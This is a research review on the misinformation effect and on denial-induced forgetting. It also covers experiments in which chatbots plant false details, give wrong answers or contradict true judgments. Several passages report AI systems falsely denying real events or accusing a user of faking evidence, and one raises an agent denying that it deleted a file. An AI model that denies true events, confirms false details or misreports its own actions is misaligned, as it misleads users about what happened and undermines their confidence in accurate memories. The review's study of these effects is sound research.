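Asch's participants could look at the lines again after hearing the majority's answer, but a witness usually can't see the event again. Once the robbery is over or someone has deleted the log, the only evidence against a false statement is what the witness remembers. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how false statements affect memory, mostly by adding details that the witness never saw. Fewer experiments have tested denials of something the witness did see.

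### False details that go unnoticed

In most of these experiments, people first watch an event, such as a film of a crime. Some of them then receive false information about it, often in the wording of a question. Finally, everyone takes a memory test about the original event. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed 1,242 people slides of a car accident involving a pedestrian. Those who later received misleading information, for example about a road sign, answered less accurately. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. Its size varies, but in one experiment by Okado and Stark, people remembered false details as part of the event about 47% of the time.

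*Planting misinformation in the human mind*, a 2005 review by Loftus, explains much of this with a principle called discrepancy detection. Memories are more likely to change if people don't immediately notice that new information conflicts with what they remember. This would explain why people accept false details more readily after a delay, when the original memory has faded, and why warning them beforehand helps them resist. An excellent memory doesn't seem to protect people. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes people who can recall their own past in extraordinary detail but were as likely as anyone else to accept misinformation.

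People usually reject false information that obviously conflicts with what they saw. In 1979, Loftus reported experiments in which people saw slides of a thief taking a red wallet and then read an account that called it brown. Nearly all of them still remembered it as red. They were also less likely to accept subtler false details in the same account, probably because the obvious mistake made them suspicious of the rest. The students in the life-support simulation similarly became more careful after seeing the aid fail. An AI that denied something recent and memorable might therefore convince few people and make people doubt its other statements.

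But people who notice a conflict don't always trust their memory. Loftus describes a witness who remembers a stop sign, reads about a yield sign and concludes, "I guess I must be wrong." Deferring to the source can be reasonable if the memory is vague and the source is usually right.

A wrong answer on the test also doesn't prove that the original memory is gone. In 1985, McCloskey and Zaragoza argued that misinformation has no effect on that memory. Suppose a burglar picks up a hammer and a later account calls it a screwdriver. The usual test offers both tools as answers, and many people choose the screwdriver. McCloskey and Zaragoza offered a hammer and a wrench instead, and people usually chose the hammer. They concluded that some people who choose the screwdriver on the usual test never stored the detail and accept the suggestion instead of guessing, while others remember both versions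 but trust the account. Later analyses found small misinformation effects even on this kind of test, so misinformation probably does some damage to memory as well.

### When another witness denies a true detail

Misinformation often works because people are paying attention to something else. Someone asked about a camera near the robbers' car may think about the camera and never question whether there was a car. But someone who has just described a detail will almost certainly notice the conflict when told that it wasn't there. The principle of discrepancy detection therefore suggests that people should resist denials easily.

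Merckelbach, van Roermund and Candel (2007), in *Effects of collaborative recall*, found otherwise. Ninety undergraduates each watched complex scenes with a confederate, who was secretly working for the experimenters. The two then took turns recalling details. In one condition, the confederate denied true details the student had just mentioned. In another, the confederate suggested false ones. Later, the students recalled the scenes again without the confederate.

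Of the 29 students who had faced denials, 21 (72%) left out a detail that they had mentioned earlier and the confederate had denied. By comparison, 52% of those who had heard false details included them in their own accounts. Some of the 21 would probably have left out a detail anyway, because people rarely list exactly the same things twice, so 72% is an upper limit on the share of students the denials affected.

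In *Denials in informal co-witness conversations do not affect memory for witnessed events*, Bücken, Mangiulli and Otgaar (2024) found no significant effect of a co-witness's denials on memory. Ninety people, in pairs, watched a four-and-a-half-minute compilation of scenes from a feature film in which a man attacked a woman physically and sexually. The next day, each pair discussed it. In 31 pairs, the researchers had secretly instructed one person to deny either all the physical violence or all the sexual violence. About a week after the film, everyone answered yes-or-no questions online about whether they remembered seeing particular details.

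People whose partners had denied things recognized 64% of the true details, compared with 66% for people in honest pairs and 67% for the deniers. In a Bayesian analysis, the results were about six times more likely if the groups did not differ than if they did.

The choice of film may explain much of the difference between the two experiments' results. The denials were about the film's most shocking events, and Bücken and colleagues suggest that people remember such events too well for a partner's denial to matter. On a short test right after the film, the people who would later face denials answered every question correctly.

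Many of the denials were also weak. Of the 27 people who denied anything, 16 said they had not seen something, 19 said they did not remember it, and some said both. A partner who doesn't remember a kick has not contradicted someone who does. Even "I didn't see that" could mean the speaker looked away. An AI that answers "that didn't happen" makes a stronger claim, so it may be harder to dismiss.

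The tests also differed. Students in the 2007 experiment chose which details to mention, so they could leave out any they had become unsure of. With a yes-or-no question, the detail is brought up again and the person has to answer, so someone who would not have volunteered it might still say yes.

Finally, the later experiment could have missed a small effect. The researchers tried to include four denied details in each pair's test, but their main analysis did not separate these from undisputed details. If some people had given up one detail each, the group's average would hardly have changed.

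Other research on denials is just as mixed. *Disowned recollections* (Mazzoni, Clark and Nash, 2014) cites two earlier studies in which getting people to deny real events was very difficult or impossible. It also cites three, including the one by Merckelbach and colleagues, in which false information made people less likely to report true details. None of the five measured what people remembered separately from what they believed.

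### Trace, belief and report

The psychologist Hartmut Blank distinguishes three things that can be confused in a memory test. The trace is what the person has stored, the belief is their judgment that what comes to mind really happened, and the report is what they tell someone else. Bücken and colleagues explain that, under this theory, informational influence can weaken the belief, while normative influence affects the report.

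The reports of the 21 students who left out a denied detail can't show whether they had forgotten it, stopped believing it or decided not to argue. The students who were misled scored higher on a questionnaire about compliance, the tendency to go along with other people, which suggests that some of them were avoiding disagreement. But the confederate was absent from the final test, so open pressure can't easily explain all the omissions.

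Mazzoni and colleagues measured memory and belief separately. They filmed 24 people copying 28 simple actions, such as saluting or rubbing a table, for 12 seconds each. Two days later, the participants watched genuine clips from their session and rated, from 1 to 8, how well they remembered each action and how strongly they believed they had done it. A few hours later, the researchers falsely told them that two of the clips were fakes and that they had never performed those actions.

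Belief in those two actions fell significantly, but the memory ratings did not. Participants rated their memory at least two points above their belief for 2% of these actions before the denial and 29% afterward. None of the 25 memory qualities they rated, such as clarity and visual detail, distinguished the memories they still believed from those they doubted. Psychologists use the term "nonbelieved memory" for a memory that feels real but that the person no longer believes.

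The label can exaggerate what happened, since someone who rates their memory 8 and their belief 6 meets the definition but still thinks the event probably occurred. The rate was close to the 30% in an earlier experiment by Clark and colleagues, who gave people false memories of actions and then truthfully told them that those actions had never happened. In both experiments, people could rely on little except their memories and the researcher's word, and falsely denying a true memory lowered belief about as often as truthfully denying a false one.

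The researcher also gave participants a reason to distrust their memories, since a doctored video could explain why they remembered something that had never happened. Bing and Gemini 3 Pro gave their users reasons to distrust the evidence too, but those users could look for more evidence, while the participants had no other source to consult. The actions were deliberately unremarkable, and Mazzoni and colleagues expect that more striking experiences would be harder, though not impossible, to undermine.

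### Who issues the denial

*Denial-Induced Forgetting* (Otgaar, Howe and colleagues, 2016) compared denials from two sources. In the second experiment, 100 students watched a video of an electrician stealing from a house and then answered questions about it. For one group of 25, the experimenter denied some of their correct answers. For another, a confederate posing as a fellow participant did so. The next day, the students rated their memory of each detail and their belief in it.

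Students who heard denials from the experimenter averaged 0.44 nonbelieved memories of true details, compared with 0.04 for students who answered honestly and heard no denials. Students who heard denials from the confederate averaged 0.13, which did not differ significantly from the honest group. The difference between the experimenter and confederate groups was not significant either, though Otgaar and colleagues plausibly suggest that students trusted the experimenter more. In their first experiment, which used still pictures, even the experimenter's denials had no significant effect on nonbelieved memories.

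The table compares the denial experiments.

| Experiment | Who denied the detail | How memory was tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merckelbach and colleagues | Confederate posing as a witness | Free recall | 72% left out a denied detail |
| Bücken and colleagues | Another participant | Yes-or-no questions a week after the film | No significant effect |
| Otgaar and colleagues, video | Experimenter | Ratings the next day | More nonbelieved memories |
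| Otgaar and colleagues, video | Confederate | Ratings the next day | No significant effect |
| Mazzoni and colleagues | Experimenter with an explanation | Ratings in the same session | Belief fell, memory did not |

The results suggest that denials affect what people believe or report more often than they affect the memory itself. Denials seem to have the most effect when the detail is unremarkable and the person denying it appears to know the facts. No single experiment has varied all of these conditions, so this way of reconciling the results is tentative.

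Scoboria and Henkel have proposed a model of how people respond when someone disputes a memory. In this model, people compare the strength of the memory with the credibility of the other person's statement, and consider how agreeing or disagreeing would affect the relationship. Depending on the result, they may defend the memory, reject the statement, go along with it outwardly or give the memory up.

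Most people have little reason to protect their relationship with a chatbot, so its credibility should matter more. That credibility will depend on what the AI is denying. A chatbot has no special knowledge of what a user saw on the street, but a software agent that denies deleting a file is more like the experimenter, because it did the work and the user may assume it has a record. A user who saw the file disappear but no longer has the log may doubt their memory, even if the agent never checked what it did.

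People who give in to a denial may also repeat it. Otgaar and colleagues tested how this affects memory by telling some students to deny everything they were asked about. The next day, these students were more likely to forget that they had discussed the details with the experimenter, but their memory of the pictures or video was not significantly worse. In the 2024 experiment, the participants who made denials did not forget the conversation. Some other experiments have found damage to memory of the event, but most have not. Outwardly agreeing with an AI to end an argument therefore probably has little effect on a person's memory of what they saw.

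### Chatbots that plant false details

The best-known experiments on AI and false memory use the original three-stage procedure. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 200 people watch a silent security video of an armed robbery, then divided them into four groups of 50. One group went straight to the memory test. The others first answered 25 questions, five of which contained false details. For example, one question mentioned the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

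One group answered these questions in an online survey, and another answered them in a chat with a scripted "AI police chatbot". The last group used a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and also commented on their answers. If someone accepted a false detail, this chatbot confirmed it and often elaborated. When a participant agreed that there was a camera near the car, it praised their attention to detail and said the footage might show the robbers' faces.

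All four groups took the memory test the same day, and nearly everyone took it again about a week later. Each participant could report up to five false memories, and the table shows the share of those five that they reported.

| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot with feedback | 36.4% | 36.8% |

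The GPT-4 chatbot led to significantly more false memories on the first day than any other condition. The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey, so the chat format alone had no clear effect. The GPT-4 chatbot's feedback seems to have mattered more, because it repeated the false details and made them sound confirmed, and repetition is known to strengthen misinformation. A human interviewer who gave the same feedback might have had the same effect, but the experiment did not include one.

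The chatbot group had a higher rate of false memories than the group that wasn't asked misleading questions, but the gap shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16 in a week. The chatbot group's rate barely changed, while the other group's nearly doubled. The test may have caused some of that increase, because everyone had to answer questions about the false details, including whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo.

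Chan and colleagues also report that people who used the GPT-4 chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as those who saw no misleading questions, with averages of 1.02 and 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 3. But any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1, so the 0.48 average must include zeros for people who had no false memories. Some of the gap reflects how many people had false memories rather than how confident they were in them.

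The test did not separate memory from belief either. A participant counted as having a false memory if they leaned even slightly toward yes. Some may have remembered seeing a car, while others may have remembered only that a police chatbot with access to the evidence had mentioned one.

One exchange in the study came close to a denial. The chatbot asked about a robber with a tattoo, and a participant replied that they weren't sure there was one. None of the robbers had a tattoo, but the chatbot answered that the reply did not match "the records we have" and suggested that the tattoo might have been hard to notice. The participant later reported having seen it. This is a single example, and the researchers did not analyze such exchanges separately. It is also the reverse of a false denial, because the chatbot insisted that something absent had been there.

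*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2025) tested misinformation about something people had read. After reading an article, 180 participants either did nothing further, read an honest or misleading summary, or discussed the article with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. The same false details can therefore distort memory more in a conversation than in a text, at least when people can't go back to the original.

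According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, the researchers also concluded that these interventions made people less confident in accurate memories. A false denial might have the same effect. But Chan and colleagues found that confidence in true memories did not differ significantly between their four groups. The 2025 experiment tested only immediate recall, so it can't show whether the loss of confidence lasted.

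Altered pictures can also give people false memories. The MIT Media Lab describes an experiment in which people saw original images and later saw altered versions. AI-generated videos made from AI-edited images produced 2.05 times as many false recollections as unedited images did. Someone who disagrees with an AI and checks their memory against a picture it supplies may therefore end up replacing that memory.

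All of these experiments planted false details, and none systematically tested an AI that denied true ones. There appears to be no published experiment in which people see an event, can no longer view it, and then hear an AI flatly deny that part of it happened. The results suggest that chatbots can influence what people report about the past, but they don't show how often a chatbot could persuade someone to give up a memory.

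An AI can also deny something it said earlier in the conversation, such as a suggestion it made. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested how well people remember whether an idea came from them or from an AI. When people recognized an idea, they remembered its source only about 39% of the time and otherwise had to guess. For elaborations of those ideas, they remembered the source about 62% of the time. People may therefore have little basis for disputing an AI's denial unless they can reread the chat.

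### What a later correction repairs

Learning that a statement was false does not always undo its effect on memory. Loftus and colleagues cite an analysis by Blank and Launay in which warnings given after misinformation reduced its effect by nearly half on average. Some warnings removed the effect completely, while others did not reduce it at all. The content of the warnings varied widely. Higham et al. (2017) explain that a warning may identify the false details, discredit the source or reveal why the researchers misled people.

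Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, tested how specific a correction needs to be. In their second experiment, 439 students watched a video of a theft. Leading questions then falsely suggested to some of them that a woman's gray jacket was red and that the thief had taken a camera, when he had taken a wallet. At the end of the session, some students received no explanation, and others received a typical debriefing that told them they had seen misinformation. A third group received an enhanced debriefing, which explained how memory errors occur and identified the false detail about the stolen item but did not mention the jacket.

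About a week later, the students took the memory test again. The table shows how many of the students who had originally accepted each false detail still accepted it.

| Explanation | Still reported a camera | Still reported a red jacket |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 77% |
| Typical debriefing | 65% | 78% |
| Enhanced debriefing, identifying only the stolen item | 18% | 74% |

The enhanced debriefing removed the overall misinformation effect for the stolen item but barely reduced it for the jacket, even though the students had just read a detailed explanation of how memory goes wrong. They knew they had received false information but evidently couldn't tell which of their memories to doubt. The standard notice that an AI can make mistakes is even vaguer than the debriefing, so it probably does little to correct a memory that a particular answer has altered.

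The specific correction also helped students who had never accepted the false detail about the theft, raising their average confidence from 3.37 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. People who resist a false statement may still benefit from hearing that they were right.

But the test can't show that students recovered their original memories. Those who knew the camera was false had only two answers left, so some could have picked the wallet by guessing or because the debriefing pointed them to it. In Blank's terms, the correction repaired the report and probably the belief, but not necessarily the memory trace.

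Other studies show that a corrected memory can still feel real. In *Experimentally evoking nonbelieved memories for childhood events* (Otgaar, Scoboria and Smeets, 2013), researchers led people to remember childhood events that had never happened and then told them the truth. Afterward, 13% of adults and 15% of children still had the memory but no longer believed it. Greenspan and Loftus quote one participant who accepted a father's word that there had been no hot-air balloon ride but said, "I really still have images of the balloon."

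The same separation of memory and belief could make a false denial easier to correct. If the denial has weakened only the belief, the person can rely on the memory again once they learn that the AI was wrong. Someone whose memory was faint to begin with can only choose whether to trust the denial or the correction. No study seems to have tested either case.

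## Experiments with chatbots that give wrong answers

Several research teams have let people consult an AI while secretly controlling its answers. Most of these AIs gave reasons in fluent sentences, unlike an alarm in a simulated cockpit.

Someone who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer may have had no answer before, or may have given up their own. Only giving up an answer resembles accepting a false denial. To tell the two apart, researchers need to record what people think before they see the AI's answer, and the two largest projects did not.

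### Puzzles with a faulty assistant

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. Each participant worked on seven short puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

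In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone, and 238 could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was instructed to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was instructed to give the wrong one. The chatbot group's results include the puzzles, nearly half of the total, for which people never opened the chat.

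Although the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than people working alone. However, access hurt them on particular puzzles that they would otherwise have solved.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who opened the chat and received a wrong answer followed it 79.8% of the time. Across all three experiments, the rate was 73.2%. This pooled figure includes a group that earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. People rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle in 19.7% of the pooled cases, and rejected it but made a different mistake in 7.1%.

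Both figures leave out people who didn't open the chat. In the first experiment, participants opened it for 52.8% of the puzzles on which it would give a wrong answer, so they followed the wrong answer on about 42% of all such puzzles.

Many of the people who followed the chatbot would have been wrong anyway, because it gave the tempting wrong answer to these puzzles. The group without a chatbot solved about 46% of them, while people who opened the chat and saw the wrong answer solved at most 20%. If those people would have done as well alone as the group without a chatbot, the chatbot caused about a third of the errors that people made by following it. In the rest, it confirmed or replaced a mistake that they would have made without it.

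Shaw and Nave call this behavior "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But they count every case in which someone followed a wrong answer as surrender, and people's answers alone don't show how carefully they scrutinized the AI's. Someone might have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing because it matched their own first thought.

As with an open test log, everything needed to refute the chatbot was on the screen, but working out the price of the ball takes more effort than reading a log line. Participants gave only one answer, after any consultation with the chatbot, so the experiment can't distinguish people who gave up a correct solution from people who never had one.

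Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. People whose chatbot was wrong more often were not significantly less confident, so the wrong answers apparently did little to make them suspicious. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to.

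### Time limits, rewards and feedback

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Their accuracy without the chatbot was 32.6%, compared with 46.9% for people with no time limit. But when they opened the chat and the chatbot's answer was wrong, they followed it about as often as people with no time limit did (72.3% versus 74.6%).

In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer. They also learned immediately whether each answer was right. The table compares them with participants who received neither the rewards nor the feedback.

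| Measure | No rewards or feedback | Rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Wrong chatbot answers rejected after opening the chat | 20.0% | 42.3% |

Rewards and feedback moved people toward appropriate reliance on the chatbot. People rejected its wrong answers more than twice as often. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2%, compared with 87.6%), so they had not become suspicious of everything it said.

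But participants given rewards and feedback also did much better without the chatbot. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points in the group without rewards and by about 19 in the group with them. The drop could be larger in the rewarded group because its accuracy without the chatbot was higher. Rewards and feedback therefore made people more accurate, but they did not reduce the harm from a wrong chatbot compared with having no chatbot.

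The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, since the same people received both. Feedback may have mattered a lot, because it revealed the chatbot's mistakes almost as soon as people accepted them.

### Film details and "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether an AI makes people less willing to decline to answer when they are unsure. In five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and a character's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. Participants could leave any answer blank or write that they didn't know.

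The researchers chose details that were unlikely to be in a language model's training data, and the model Step 3.5 Flash got nearly all of them wrong. Participants could query the model live in the first experiment and saw its saved answers in the others. For example, the saved answers described the football team's shirts as blue, yellow, or white with dark blue trim, when the uniform is white and red.

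In one experiment with 310 people, those without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined only 3%. In another, average confidence was 29.6 on a 100-point scale without the AI and 75.9 with it. People who say "I don't know" report low confidence, but this can explain little of the gap, because people without the AI declined only 17% of the questions in that experiment. Even if they had rated their confidence at zero on all of those, their average for the other questions would have been only about 36.

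Accuracy fell as confidence rose. In the three experiments that measured accuracy, people with nothing at stake answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it. Their score with the AI was close to what they would have got by copying it every time, which was roughly 6 to 11% because the researchers accepted one or two of the 18 saved answers as correct.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the AI must have displaced answers that people knew or could have guessed. If it had only supplied answers to people who had none, people with the AI would have given at least as many correct answers as people without it, but they gave about 18 fewer per 100 questions. This comparison can't show that anyone overturned a judgment, though, because a person who asks the AI before trying to recall the uniform never forms one.

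The researchers also argue that this can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But nobody told the participants that the AI was unreliable on these questions, and they got no feedback that would have shown it. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. It was reasonable for participants to guess that a chatbot knew more about films than they did. The experiments don't show how often people would decline to answer if they knew the AI's record.

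### Stakes and unrequested advice

Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's answer also appeared automatically beside each question. The table gives the results from the two experiments that reminded people of the stakes before every question. The figures without AI come from the experiment in which other participants could request advice. Those from the other experiment were similar.

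| AI advice | Money at stake | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 32% | 28% |
| None | Yes | 41% | 27% |
| On request | No | 2% | 11% |
| On request | Yes | 8% | 16% |
| Shown automatically | No | 1% | 7% |
| Shown automatically | Yes | 7% | 14% |

With money at stake, people who could request advice did so on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3, and they gave more correct answers. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without the AI. At these rates, they would lose about 6 cents per question, compared with about half a cent for people without the AI and nothing for someone who declined every question.

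Showing the advice automatically made little difference, probably because most people asked for it when they had the choice. The result matters for search engines and other software that display AI answers unprompted, because an AI's opinion can replace "I don't know" even when people didn't seek it out.

These experiments are relevant here because people who have watched *Bend It Like Beckham* have seen the uniform but, like eyewitnesses, have only their memory to check the AI's answer against. That memory may be faint, and a fluent answer about yellow shirts with black trim could easily seem more reliable.

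But the experiments don't test what happens when an AI openly contradicts people, because the participants never told it what they remembered. The AI also offered a false detail rather than denying a true one. Many of the American participants had probably never seen *Like a Cat on a Highway*, an Italian comedy used in one question, and the researchers didn't compare people who had seen the films with people who hadn't. The results therefore combine people who doubted a memory with people who had nothing to remember. They are good evidence that people can repeat an AI's answer when they would otherwise have said they didn't know, but much weaker evidence that an AI can make people abandon a memory.

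### Confident wording

A false denial is usually a flat statement, so part of its effect might come from its tone. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, isolated tone by giving 304 people AI answers with similar content in different wording. Some answers hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure", some were neutral, and some used expressions such as "undoubtedly". The researchers also varied how many facts, statistics and sources the answers contained. Participants judged factual claims and opinions on a 100-point scale before and after seeing the AI's answer.

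On average, people moved 10.6 points toward the AI's position after a hedged answer, 15.6 after a neutral one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. Neutral answers also made people significantly more likely to switch sides than hedged ones did, but emphatic answers did not. More detailed answers made people move further and switch sides more often.

The analysis compared neutral and emphatic answers with hedged ones but not with each other, so the gap between 15.6 and 13.2 could be due to chance and doesn't establish that emphasis backfires. The results do suggest that most of the effect of confidence comes from leaving out the hedge, and that adding "undoubtedly" gains little. ChatGPT's reply about the capture of Maduro, "That didn't happen", would count as neutral in this experiment, so a false denial can sound as certain as the most persuasive answers did without a forceful tone.

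On factual claims, however, the AI was always right, so moving toward it made people more accurate. The experiment shows how tone affects persuasion but not how it affects people's ability to reject errors. Wu and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Kim and colleagues, who found that people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when it said "I'm not sure, but...".

People who started with strong beliefs changed them less, and tone and detail had less effect on them. Someone looking at a calendar has a very strong belief about the year, so tone would probably have little effect on them. Tone should matter more to someone trying to recall a uniform from a film they saw years ago.

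### Confident accusations

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) seems to have found the opposite effect of confidence. In the study, 373 people judged whether short written accounts, such as a description of a car accident, were true or false. Each account came with the verdict of a supposed AI lie detector, shown on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true). Participants then marked their own judgment on the same scale. The more confident the AI was that someone had lied, the further people's judgments were from its verdict.

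Wu and colleagues measured how far people moved toward the AI, whereas Loconte and colleagues measured how far from it people ended up. A more confident verdict can therefore have more influence by the first measure and meet more resistance by the second. Suppose someone would rate an account at 10 without help. If the AI rates it at −5, the person might move 7 points, to 3, and end up 8 points from the AI. If the AI gives a more confident rating of −45, the person might move 25 points, to −15, and still be 30 points from the AI.

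Loconte and colleagues' results don't show that confidence made the AI less persuasive. Participants didn't judge the accounts before seeing the AI's verdict, so the experiment can't show how much the verdict changed their judgments. The experiment also expressed the AI's confidence as a number, which may affect people differently from emphatic words.

The difference between accusations and other verdicts is more convincing. When the AI judged an account to be a lie, people's ratings were on average 19.4 points closer to "true" than its verdict, but when it judged an account to be true, their ratings were only 5.3 points closer to "lie". The average size of the gap for "true" verdicts did not change significantly as the AI became more confident.

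Loconte and colleagues suggest that people normally assume others are honest and are reluctant to accuse someone without good reason. Participants who thought they were better than the AI at detecting lies also departed further from its verdicts. Most people are poor at detecting lies, and departing from the AI made these participants less accurate. The researchers correctly told one group that its detector was right 89% of the time. Given one true and one false account, that detector would rate the true one as more truthful about 90% of the time, but the people using it did so only about 76% of the time.

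Some false denials include an accusation, as when Gemini 3 Pro told Andrej Karpathy that he had faked his evidence. People might resist an accusation even more strongly when they are the ones accused, but this experiment tested only accusations against strangers.

### Contradicting an answer already given

In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) recorded people's judgments before an AI contradicted them. In an online experiment, 81 people each read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each one, they chose among three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard an AI voice recommend a diagnosis and give reasons in two or three sentences. Half of the recommendations differed from the person's choice. Finally, the participants chose a diagnosis and rated their confidence again.

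Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the cases in which the AI recommended a different one, compared with 1.2% of the cases in which it agreed. This directly measures how often people overturned their own judgments. Results from Wu and colleagues imply a similar rate, with participants switching to the AI's side about half the time when it opposed theirs.

Confidence rose by an average of 0.96 points when the AI agreed and fell by an average of 0.09 when it disagreed. The average fall was small because it combines two groups with opposite changes. People who kept their diagnosis became 0.36 points less confident, while people who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. These results did not differ significantly between human-sounding and mechanical voices.

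Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the uneven changes as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that supports what one already believes. But people who weigh the AI's advice correctly can show the same pattern. Suppose a person gives their own diagnosis a 60% chance and each of two alternatives 20%, and thinks the AI picks the right diagnosis 70% of the time and each wrong one 15% of the time. If the AI agrees with them, their confidence should rise to about 88%. If it picks an alternative, that alternative becomes the most likely diagnosis, at about 54%. The person should switch to it, and their stated confidence falls only from 60% to 54% because it now refers to the new diagnosis.

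The people who kept their diagnosis are better evidence of bias, because their confidence was in the same diagnosis both times and still fell only a little. But they may have been the ones with the lowest opinion of the AI's ability, in which case a small fall was reasonable.

The experiment can't show whether switching was a mistake, because the researchers didn't count any of the diagnoses as correct. They chose plausible alternatives, and the participants had no medical records or images to check. The AI also argued for another diagnosis without mentioning the participants' own choices, so it never told them they were wrong. The 45.7% figure therefore shows how readily people give up a tentative opinion, which is much easier than disbelieving what they can see.

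### Reasons for a false verdict

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which an AI told people that some true news headlines were false. The 589 participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). The AI then told them whether it was true or false, and they could revise their rating. Some participants received only this verdict, while others also received a reason written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Both groups saw a mixture of right and wrong verdicts.

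The researchers estimated that a wrong verdict without a reason lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points and raised belief in false ones by 0.71. Adding a reason increased these effects by 0.72 and 0.32 points. Reasons made false verdicts more persuasive, as they did for the AI voice that answered moral dilemmas, but verdicts without reasons already had a considerable effect.

When the AI called a true headline false, it contradicted a judgment the person had just recorded. In form, this is the closest of these experiments to a false denial. However, the participants had little evidence of their own, because they hadn't witnessed the events and could rely only on general knowledge and how plausible the headline sounded. The reported effects are also averages on a scale, so they don't show how many people abandoned a firmly held belief.

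Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be partly because people who already lean toward the truth have more room to change their ratings when an AI pushes them away from it than when it agrees with them. The researchers suggest instead that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. The experiment did not test either possibility.

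People who did better on puzzles like those in the experiments by Shaw and Nave were not significantly better at resisting the false verdicts. This may be because careful thought can expose a wrong price for a ball when the puzzle contains all the necessary facts, but can't show whether a headline is true if the reader doesn't know what happened.

Careful thought can help people judge the explanation itself. The researchers checked whether each reason, if true, would support the verdict. False verdicts were less persuasive when it would not. Readers can make this check without knowing the facts, but it exposes only bad logic. Bing's suggestion that its user's phone had a virus would pass, since a virus could make a phone show the wrong date. The user needed another source for the date to refute it.

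## What catching an error does to trust

A person who catches an AI in a false denial has avoided one mistake but still has to decide how much to trust its next answer. Losing trust is often reasonable, but it becomes harmful when the person then rejects good advice.

### Mistakes on easy items

*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) cites a 2006 experiment in which Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson had people search for targets with an automated aid. The aid missed only easy targets for some participants and only difficult ones for others. Those who saw it miss easy targets trusted it less. They also disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where it was not making those mistakes, and performed worse overall.

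Müller studied errors that look much like false denials. In her first experiment, 33 people rated a simulated AI that was supposed to highlight everyone near a railway track. They saw the original image beside the AI's version and could tell whom it had missed. Ratings fell when the AI missed someone, and fell further when that person was in plain sight. But where the people in the image stood relative to the track affected ratings most, even though an instruction video had explained that the AI could not assess danger. The possible consequences of an error can therefore affect people's opinion of an AI even when those consequences are no evidence of its ability.

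### When an easy mistake is informative

A mistake on an easy question is often good evidence about a person's ability. Suppose a strong mathematics student gets an easy question wrong 2% of the time and a weak student 20%, while on a hard question they are wrong 40% and 80% of the time. If a student is equally likely to be strong or weak, a wrong answer to the easy question raises the probability that the student is weak to 91%, compared with 67% for a wrong answer to the hard question.

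This reasoning works for an AI only if it tends to do worse on the questions that people find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 school mathematics problems. It solved 82% of them, while people solved 67%, but its success was unrelated to how hard people found each problem. Participants predicting its answers still expected it to do worse on the problems that people found hard, though less strongly than when they predicted another person's answers. They also lost more confidence in it after a failure if the problem was easy. Current models are far better at mathematics, but the experiment's main finding is about people's expectations.

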